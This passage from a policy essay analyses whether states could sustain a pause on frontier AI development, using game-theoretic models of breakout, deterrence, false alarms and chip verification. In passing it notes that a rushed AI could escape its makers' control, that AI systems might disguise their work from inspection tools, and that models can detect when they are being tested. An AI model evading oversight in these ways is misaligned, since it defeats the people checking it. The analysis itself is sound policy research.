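*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. The larger economy grows faster. If one country starts at 25 and another at 20, the first is 3.5 times as large as the second by the time it has grown tenfold, and 26 times as large by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

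The formula assumes that countries do not trade. If they do, the relevant unit is the trading bloc, and a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought estimates that a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring the US share to about 70%, and notes that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. Breaking off trade would be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a very fast-growing economy could soon recover the loss.

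Copying is the more serious obstacle. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. AI might show workers in German factories how to build better robots, which Germany would then have. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own companies and citizens richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It considers an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips the most likely form of that effort.

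Such an effort would be hard to hide. Rivals would see the export bans, the new factories and the growth figures, and could resume their own development while they still had a large share of the world economy. The economic route makes a decisive advantage more plausible over a decade or so, but it adds little to what a party could gain from a few months of secret work.

### Would second place still be rich?

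A country can also want the economic benefits of AI for their own sake. Forecasts of those benefits differ enormously. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that growth about ten times as fast as today's is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is not justified. A RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. From a baseline of 2% a year, that would make the economy about twice as large after 20 years as it would otherwise have been.

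Little of this has appeared so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

The historical evidence on how followers would fare is mixed. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. But Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The United States and China both have advanced industry and their own AI companies, so whichever came second would probably resemble Japan more than Mali. Much would also depend on how many foreign companies sold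 AI to the follower. If several competed, most of the gains could go to the buyers, but a monopoly could keep them for itself.

Economic growth is therefore a weaker reason for a state to break a hold than military fear. In a hold at the level of top human experts, existing AI could already do a great deal of work, so a party would forgo only the extra growth from still better systems. (A company may see this differently, since a lead of a few months can bring it revenue and investment that would otherwise go to a competitor.)

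### What governments believe about the prize

A government decides whether to break out based on what it expects to gain, and it may be wrong. AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

American officials describe AI as a contest to win. President Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI.

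China's government also aims to lead. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but that goal concerns research and industry and does not mention a race to AGI. Tan treats China's state investment in data centres as part of a full-blown arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research that found no support for this view in Chinese public rhetoric or in the available evidence on investment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still judges that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

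None of these official statements shows that a government expects a decisive strategic advantage. "Winning" could mean larger exports, a stronger army or national prestige. But a rival has to guess which one the speaker means, and talk of winning can persuade it to start the race that the speaker claimed had already begun.

Fear about nuclear forces could have a similar effect. A government that wrongly believed its submarines had become visible might put its weapons on higher alert or attack first in a crisis. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models US–China rivalry and finds that "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs worsen both competition and instability. For now, many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which reduces the temptation. Clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could quickly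 change their minds.

A government could break a hold just because it believes that doing so would bring a decisive advantage. Suppose a mutual hold is worth 4 to a government, a breakout that brings a decisive advantage is worth 10, and a breakout that brings only a brief lead is worth 2. Breaking out then looks better if the government puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 25%. If it estimates 10%, it expects 2.8 from breaking out and keeps to the hold, but if it estimates 40%, it expects 5.2 and breaks out, even if the true chance is close to zero.

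## Why might the threat of retaliation fail to enforce a hold?

The payoff tables so far describe parties that choose only once. In practice, they choose again every month or year, so a party that breaks the hold can expect its rivals to resume development too. This threat can keep parties to their promise even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if the rivals can still retaliate after a breakout.

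### How repeated play enforces a promise

Suppose two parties decide in every round whether to hold or advance, and each follows a grim trigger strategy, which means holding until the other side advances and then advancing in every later round. The discount factor, δ, is how much each party values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. With a δ of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each round of waiting.

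A party that always holds gets C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A party that breaks out gets T once and then R in every later round, worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1), the threat of retaliation can enforce a hold without an outside authority only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, holding is worth 30 and breaking out only 14.

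The threat of retaliation can sustain a hold only if the game has no known last round. Abraham and colleagues explain that if both sides know when the game will end, both advance in the final round because no punishment can follow. Neither side then has a reason to hold in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A hold with a fixed end date has this weakness, unless the parties expect to renew it.

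*IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, notes that repeated-game models usually leave out stocks of arms or knowledge that last from one round to the next. A party that breaks the hold for a year keeps what it learned, so its rivals start from behind when they resume.

### When a breakout can end the game

A large enough lead could put the winner beyond punishment altogether. The numbers that follow are only illustrative. Keep δ at 0.9 and suppose that a breakout wins outright with probability *q*. Winning is worth 100, the same as getting 10 in every round for ever. A failed breakout starts an endless race and is worth 14, as before. Breaking out is then worth

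100*q* + 14(1 − *q*),

which is more than the 30 from holding once *q* exceeds about 0.19. A party with a one-in-five chance of winning would break its promise, although it expects certain retaliation if it fails.

In an ordinary repeated game, patience makes cooperation possible. Here it hardly helps, because a patient party also values a lasting victory more. If the winner gets 10 a round forever, the threshold for *q* rises only from 0.19 to 0.22 as δ approaches 1.

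Fearon described the same problem using two gunslingers in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may be killed and unable to retaliate.

Holding is also less attractive when each party fears that its rival will break out first. Suppose there is a 5% chance in every round that the rival breaks out and wins, leaving the other party with nothing from then on. The value of holding then falls from 30 to about 21. If a failed breakout is still worth 14, a party now does better to break out at any *q* above 8%. Its rival can reason the same way, so two parties that both preferred the hold could still abandon it.

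How far this applies to states depends on whether winning at AI would leave the loser unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that it would, in an essay in RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends on how much each side cares as well as how strong it is. The United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, despite having a far larger arsenal and economy. If nuclear forces would survive a breakout, *q* is close to zero between nuclear states and retaliation remains possible, but companies have no such protection from each other.

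### Two RAND models of the race

Abraham and colleagues build the end of the game into their model. Two countries choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to reach AGI eventually. Let *G* be how much better it is to arrive first than second. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival still arrives first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a catastrophe cost *c* when AGI arrives. Played once, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

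(0.5 − *x*) × *G* > *c*

and a trust dilemma if *c* is larger than the left-hand side.

In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn returns from the AI they already have. Abraham and colleagues give no values for these quantities. As an invented example, suppose *G* is 10, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 1. In each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 1 if both are cautious, 0.5 if both accelerate, 1.5 if it alone accelerates and 0 if it alone is cautious.

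A country that accelerates alone gains 2 in expected prize and loses 1, so a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. If each country has to pick one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, both accelerate. If each can instead answer the other's acceleration by accelerating in every later round (a grim trigger), both can stay cautious, but only while the chance that AGI arrives in the next round is below 50%. Above that, too little time is likely to remain for the punishment to deter them. Retaliation therefore works best when AGI is far away, but a hold at the level of top human experts would begin when AGI was close or had already arrived.

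The model fits a capability hold only loosely. Its cautious countries are still building AGI, and accelerating changes which country gets there first but not when AGI arrives. In a real hold, AGI might never arrive unless somebody broke the hold. The catastrophe cost in the model is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country gains no safety by staying cautious once its rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if a catastrophe were more likely when both countries accelerated, or if the second country could benefit from the first country's work.

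Root is more pessimistic about repeated play. His model, also for RAND, starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, or "wonder weapons" strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation can become possible once he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, and AI that pursues the wrong goals. In both models, shared danger can support restraint where the threat of punishment does not.

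### Promises that a stronger rival would not keep

Political scientists call the gunslingers' difficulty a commitment problem. Both sides know of a bargain that would leave them better off than fighting, but at least one would have reason to break it later. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

A state that expects to grow stronger would like to avoid a war now by promising its rival generous treatment later. Once it is stronger, it will have little reason to keep that promise. The rival knows this, so it may attack while it still can, even if neither side misunderstands the other.

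Powell's model shows how large the shift must be. Let Δ be the expected rise in the growing state's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers war when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to justify starting one. If it would destroy 5%, the threshold falls to just over 5 points, and if it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war would probably destroy that much, so by this formula fear of a breakout would not justify starting one. Sabotaging a data centre destroys far less, so a state might try it over a much smaller shift if it did not expect the attack to escalate.

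If both sides keep a hold, power stops shifting between them and the motive for such an attack disappears, but it can return if one side suspects the other of a breakout. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it, mainly because of commitment problems. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers two motives for attack, which are to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival.

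How quickly a rival gains power matters as well as how much it gains. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which one state keeps demanding territory and each gain makes it stronger. As long as its power rises smoothly, the other state keeps giving way and they never fight. They can fight if one concession, such as a mountain pass, would make the demanding state's power jump. By analogy, a hold might survive a rival that edges ahead through small violations but collapse if both sides believe that a single capability threshold will be decisive.

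Better information does not always prevent an attack. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight during 1939 because it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Inspectors could likewise make a state more willing to attack by proving that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

A mistaken belief can be enough to prompt an attack. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that threats of retaliation may not deter one. A state could use cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination and hope that nobody traces them back to it.

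In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. A hold just below AGI would lengthen the period she fears, but good inspections could remove much of the ambiguity. Miles Brundage, another contributor, disagrees with her about speed because he thinks it makes developers cut corners on safety and security.

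### Two arguments that no hold could last

Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that breakout from a treaty is "too easy." His reason, in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that a government convinced enough about AGI to take its dangers seriously and sign a treaty would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. It would fear that falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. In a close race, each side would therefore be tempted to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

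Hunter Ash, another writer quoted in the essay, argues that deterrence would not stop them. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its rivals can build their own and threaten to fire back. In his view, building AGI and using it are the same act, so a rival has already lost by the time it reacts.

Aschenbrenner is probably right that awareness of the danger and awareness of the prize would grow together, but that does not settle which would matter more. His argument also depends on a lead of months being irreversible, which is far from certain between nuclear powers.

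An essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 argues that pausing is a dominated strategy, meaning that a party always does better by advancing. Its first argument is that repeated play cannot protect a pause, because some level of AI capability would give its owner a self-reinforcing lead and end the game. The essay says that cooperation needs some chance of the game continuing for ever, but this condition is too strong. If outside events had a 5% chance of ending the game in every round, it would be certain to end eventually, yet a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 would fall only to 0.855, well above the 0.5 needed for cooperation. A footnote in the essay gives a better version of the argument, which is that a player here can choose to end the game and profits by doing so.

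In its other main argument, the essay claims that nobody can tell honest safety research from secret capability work, so a party can never work out how likely its rival is to cheat. It recommends minimax regret, a rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown. Regret is the difference between what a party gets and the most it could have got, given how things turned out. The rule is to choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest.

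With the payoffs from the earlier example, a party that holds when a breakout would have won gets 30 instead of 100, a regret of 70. A party that breaks out and fails gets 14 instead of 30, a regret of 16. A party following the rule would therefore break out, even if the chance of winning were one in a million, because the rule ignores probabilities.

Accepting the rule does not make pausing a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse whatever happens. Holding does better whenever a breakout would have failed. The rule's answer also depends on how the party values a catastrophe. If a disaster is worth 0, the worst regret from breaking out is 30, compared with 70 from holding. If it is worth less than −40, the worst regret from breaking out exceeds 70 and the rule favors holding. If the rival might secretly be about to win, holding could bring a regret of nearly 100, and the disaster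 would have to be worth less than about −70 for the rule to favor holding. The essay's author accepted, in reply to a commenter, that the model assumes winning has positive value and that a risk of disaster would make victory a lottery.

### When the winner may lose too

The commenter's objection applies equally to Aschenbrenner. If an AI built in a rush could escape its makers' control, the first party to build it might gain nothing. This danger can deter a party from breaking the hold even when nobody could detect or punish the violation.

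Suppose that victory in the worked example has some chance of destroying everyone, including the winner. The table shows how high that chance must be before holding becomes the better choice. The figures and the payoffs used to calculate them are illustrative.

| Chance that a breakout wins the race (*q*) | If disaster is worth 0 | If disaster is worth −100 | If disaster is worth −900 |
|---|---|---|---|
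| 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 54% | 27% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 68% | 34% | 6.8% |

A small risk of disaster is enough to restore compliance when a breakout has only a 20% chance of winning, but at 50% the risk has to be much higher, unless the party considers disaster far worse than getting nothing. Ash says deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. The first column supports him when a breakout is likely to win, but its figures are calculated as if human extinction were no worse than getting nothing.

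The danger deters only those who believe in it. The LessWrong essay raises the concern that the party most likely to break a pause would be the most reckless one. This objection holds even if the claim about dominance is wrong.

Even parties that see the danger may break the hold if they expect a rival to break it first. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes this argument about Washington and Beijing.

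In the example, suppose a party is sure that its rival will break out in the next round and win. If the party holds, it gets 3 now and nothing afterwards. If it breaks out at once, with a 20% chance of winning and a 50% chance that victory ends in disaster, it can expect 14, counting disaster as 0. If disaster instead counts as −900 and the rival's AI would be safe, holding is far better, at 3 against −76. But if the rival's victory would be just as dangerous as its own, holding no longer protects the party from disaster, and it can expect −402 from holding and −400 from breaking out.

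## What does suspicion of cheating do to a hold?

A hold can collapse even if nobody has broken it, because each party acts on what it believes about its rivals. Verification, meaning the inspections, records and technical measures parties use to check on each other, is supposed to keep those beliefs accurate. But every monitoring system misses some cheating and sometimes reports cheating that didn't happen.

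### How a false alarm can end an honest hold

Suppose state A thinks there is a 10% chance that state B is cheating. A's monitors raise an alarm in 60% of cases when B is cheating and in 5% of cases when B is honest. (These figures are invented.) In 1,000 such situations, B would be cheating in 100, which would produce 60 alarms, and honest in 900, which would produce 45. So when A sees an alarm, the chance that B is cheating is 60 in 105, or about 57%.

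In the trust dilemma from the first section, A prefers to hold only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be holding. One alarm cuts that estimate from 90% to 43%. Holding is now worth about 1.7 to A and advancing about 1.9, so A restarts, even though there is a 43% chance that the alarm is false. Even if B was holding, it then restarts too, because having kept the hold doesn't help it if A is already advancing.

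The outcome also depends on how much A values a mutual hold. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival is holding. A puts that chance at 43%, so it would keep holding despite the alarm.

A could also check again before acting. The table assumes that the second check is independent of the first and equally accurate.

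| A's initial belief that B is cheating | After an alarm | After an alarm and a clean second check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 21% |
| 10% | 57% | 36% |
| 20% | 75% | 56% |

If A initially puts the chance of cheating at 10%, a clean second check brings its belief back below one half and preserves the hold. But the second check gives a real cheat more time, and the cheat has a 40% chance of passing it. If A starts at 20%, it restarts even after a clean second check.

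To solve this problem, A needs fewer false alarms rather than a better chance of catching cheats. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material. If A's monitors detected cheating that reliably but still gave false alarms 5% of the time, an alarm would raise A's belief that B was cheating to 67%, and A would restart just as often when B was honest. At a 5% false alarm rate, two honest states that check each other every month have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

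A clean record can offset this. After one check that raises no alarm, A's belief that B is cheating falls from 10% to 4.5%, and an alarm the next month would raise it only to 36%. But past honesty is weaker evidence if B could change its mind at any time, for instance under a new leader.

Some suspicion would survive even a clean inspection, because the suspicious party expects a guilty rival to look exactly like an innocent one. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suspects that a military complex near Beijing could hide an AGI project. He concedes that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that China's leaders would conceal any evidence of a covert programme.

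### What inspectors can count

Inspectors can check physical things most reliably. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure monitored ones are used within the rules. New chips are comparatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

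Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though it was never meant to be complete.

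Satellites can find large data centres. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need. It missed all four smaller sites in the sample. If a state deliberately hides its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers.

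*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways inspectors could supplement satellites. They could examine records from companies that supply data centres, inspect suspect sites, and check building designs for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from the IAEA.

Supporters of a hold at a high level are more confident. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, put about 99% of AI-relevant computing power in large data centres that states could declare. But the untracked 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. Smuggled chips may still sit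 in data centres large enough to find, so the 3% and 98.5% estimates don't necessarily conflict. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the plan's own team, reports "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects.

Rodriguez and Cox argue that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. During a hold, however, the open projects are paused, so a covert project only has to make some progress to get ahead. The honest parties would have perhaps 65 times as many chips to catch up with, provided they discovered the project in time. The response window is the period in which they could still respond effectively.

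The estimates above give the share of chips that inspectors might find, not the chance of catching a breach in a given month or how long that would take. Even with nuclear missiles, catching a breach can take years. According to van Loon, the Obama administration began privately raising concerns about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013, but the Trump administration did not report that Russia was deploying it until 2017. A party can also prepare to resume without yet breaking any rule, as the Soviet Union did before its 1961 nuclear tests.

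### Can inspectors tell safety work from capability work?

Counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. The previous section mentioned the claim that nobody can tell honest safety research from secret capability work. The strongest version is that a secret project could look exactly like permitted research until it gave its owner a decisive lead, so no amount of monitoring would show which it was. On this view, AI projects leak almost no evidence as they grow, unlike nuclear programmes.

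The claim is weaker against the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, because inspectors would only have to find a large training run or frontier research to establish a violation. Under a high hold, they would also have to judge what the research was for.

It may be possible to tell training apart from inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting data flow between groups of chips to a rate that is enough for answering users but too low for efficient joint training. But an AI system working on alignment and one working on capability are both doing inference, so somebody has to read their output to tell them apart.

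*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 measures that could help verify such restrictions. Automated tools could read the code, prompts and outputs at declared companies and report only suspected violations. Scher warns that users or AI systems might disguise their work, and that inspectors would need proof that the tools covered everything. The tools also work only on chips that inspectors know about.

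The best evidence for the claim is about small experiments. Scher cites a 2025 study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers made about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

But many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger clusters to learn which ones are worth using. A cheat that wanted to apply its discoveries in a large training run would probably need a data centre that inspectors already monitor, where they could review the code for unfamiliar methods. Inspectors could also test finished models for unexplained gains in ability. Scher treats such gains as grounds for investigation rather than proof of cheating, partly because models can increasingly detect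 when they are being tested.

People are another source of evidence. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to expose covert projects. Researchers usually know whether their project is about safety, even when its power consumption doesn't show it.

This source would shrink just when it was needed for a high hold because, as Scher notes, a secret project whose AI systems can do the research needs no human experts. But intensive surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people, so declared sites would be easier to monitor. The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, and is most convincing for small, secret data centres running AI systems that are already good at research.

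A hold could survive even where the claim is true. Suppose the similarity between safety and capability work raises the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 5% to 20%. An alarm would then raise A's belief that B is cheating only from 10% to 25%, and A would keep holding. If alarms were equally common in honest and dishonest cases, A would learn nothing from them and its belief would stay at 10%. The hold could still survive in a trust dilemma, since a party that begins with little suspicion has no new reason to restart. But it would fail in a prisoner's dilemma, because B will cheat unless it fears punishment, and A cannot punish cheating it cannot identify.

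*Total research transparency would be nice* argues that rivals could get round this difficulty by showing each other their research. Inspectors would then have to guess less about the purpose of declared work and could concentrate on checking whether anything was missing.

### After detection, what?

Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND, thought that Cold War debates focused too much on detecting violations. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he argued that the political and military consequences of detection are what count, because they determine whether the violator gains. A state that expects no serious response has little reason to fear being caught.

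*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) considers four kinds of consequence: world opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. In a capability hold, restoring that situation means resuming development, which may be a weak deterrent because the violator keeps its head start.

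The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why responding to a breach matters as much as detecting it. A party that breaks out alone gains 2. If monitors catch 60% of breaches and a penalty always follows, the penalty must exceed about 3.3 to deter a breach. If a penalty follows only half the time, it must exceed about 6.7. Raising detection to 90% without making the response more reliable would lower that threshold only to about 4.4, so a reliable response would do more than better monitors.

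Governments may have reasons not to respond to suspected cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), whose analysis is hostile to arms control with authoritarian rivals, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. Exposing a violation can also force a government to choose between tolerating it publicly and giving up a treaty it still values.

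After the United States formally accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, some Americans wanted to retaliate by withdrawing from that treaty or others. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2014) opposed this and recommended improving the detection and tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would help deny Russia any benefit from the violation while keeping the treaty in force. Detection can also lead to compliance. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, then corrected the violation.

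Proposals for AI often don't say how to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection and acknowledge that they do not specify what response would deter a violation. Scher and colleagues also provide for sanctions and, if necessary, for disrupting a dangerous project.

Iklé's argument is hard to reconcile with the false-alarm example. A threat to restart development after any alarm deters cheating, but carrying it out would also end many holds that neither side had broken. A government that waits for certainty avoids this mistake but gives a real cheat more time. It could instead respond in stages, by demanding an inspection after one alarm, preparing its own data centres if doubts remained, and resuming development only on strong evidence of cheating. That works only if the response window is long enough, and the rival may mistake the preparations for a breakout.

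### When inspection is itself a threat

A state may refuse inspectors to protect its security, even though refusing makes it look guilty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky without helping the inspectors' side attack or overpower the inspected state. Where no level of inspection meets both requirements, no agreement will last.

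Their model shows how good monitoring has to be. Let *d* be the chance of catching a secret arms programme in any one period, and *b* the chance that the programme succeeds in that period. Let *g* be how many times larger the gain from success is than the most that compliance could bring, with both measured against what the cheat would get if the deal broke down. If arming costs nothing, their condition for a deal that relies on outside intelligence simplifies to

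*d* ≥ (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*g* − 1).

If *g* is 3 and the programme has a 10% chance of success per period, monitors must catch at least 22% of cheating. If the chance of success is 25%, they must catch at least 67%, and if it is above one third, even perfect monitoring is not enough. AI systems that speed up research would raise *b*, the chance of success. The model has no false alarms, so it leaves out the kind of collapse described earlier and may make monitoring look safer than it is.

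The trade-off begins to matter when outside intelligence falls short and the parties need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had no weapons programme to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never satisfied the outside world, and the mistaken suspicion that Iraq was cheating contributed to the war of 2003.

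Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. Limits on the largest warships succeeded because spies could count the ships from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and cannot show that the trade-off explains the rest.

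Limits on large data centres are easier to verify than limits on AI research, because large data centres are hard to hide, while checking research can expose secrets. An inspector who reads a company's code to check its purpose may learn how to copy its best methods, and one who visits its data centres may learn how to sabotage them. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the costs of their own proposed treaty. A hold that lets AI-assisted research continue therefore needs the most intrusive inspections, at a time when the secrets they could expose are most valuable.

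Technology might ease the trade-off. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that report only their general location. They also describe data centres trusted by both sides, where inspectors could rerun a sample of declared computations without seeing secrets. They call these data centres "a tall order", and most of the methods they review need years of development. Physical inspections could begin immediately, but they reveal the most secrets.

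## Does a hold become easier to break the longer it lasts?

A hold stops capability research, but companies may keep making chips and building data centres. If they do, a party that broke the hold in the third year would have far more computing power than one that broke it in the first month, and its rivals would have less time to notice and respond.

Gan models this effect with two countries, a leader and a follower, that both stop at the level where AI first automates machine learning engineering. The follower's catch-up time is how long it would need to reach the leader's level if it secretly resumed. The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart.

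### Why a six-month lead lasts 12 months

The follower starts six months behind, at the level the leader had reached six months earlier. It advances by doing its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to close the last part through its own research.

For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed *a*, Gan derives a catch-up time of

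ln(1 + *λG*/*a*) / *λ*,

where *G* is the gap when the leader stops and *λ* is the share of it that learning closes each month. If learning at first contributes four times as much as own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead.

The 12-month figure is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan sets the learning rate to match those judgments, which implies that learning supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, a share nobody has measured.

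### How compute growth shortens the response window

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples every year, whether or not anyone is doing capability research. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so the follower could work twice as fast after one year of the hold and four times as fast after two. Learning does not speed up in the same way, because the gap stays the same. The catch-up time therefore falls by about half, from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

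An inspection standard that is good enough when a hold begins can become useless later. If inspectors need ten months to find a secret project, the leader can respond in time to a breakout that starts in the first month. If the breakout started a year later, the follower would have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors found the project, even though the visible gap between the two countries would be the same on both dates.

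### How much monitoring the parties need

Gan then works out whether the two countries would agree to enough monitoring to prevent a breakout. Survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which they split evenly if both hold or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and holding costs 0.2. These assumptions give a prisoner's dilemma:

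- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both hold.
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for a breakout that goes unanswered.
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race.
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for holding while the rival advances.

A country that discovers a breakout in time gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to restart is credible. If it restarts, the side that broke out also gets 1.0. Breaking out is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*q*, where *q* is the chance of being caught in time. Holding is worth 2.5, so breaking out is better only when *q* is below about 32%.

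Let *m* be the monthly rate at which monitoring would discover a secret project, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − exp(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than C − R = 1.5, its gain from a hold over a race, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can be met only if the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9.

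| Month of the hold | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of holding after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
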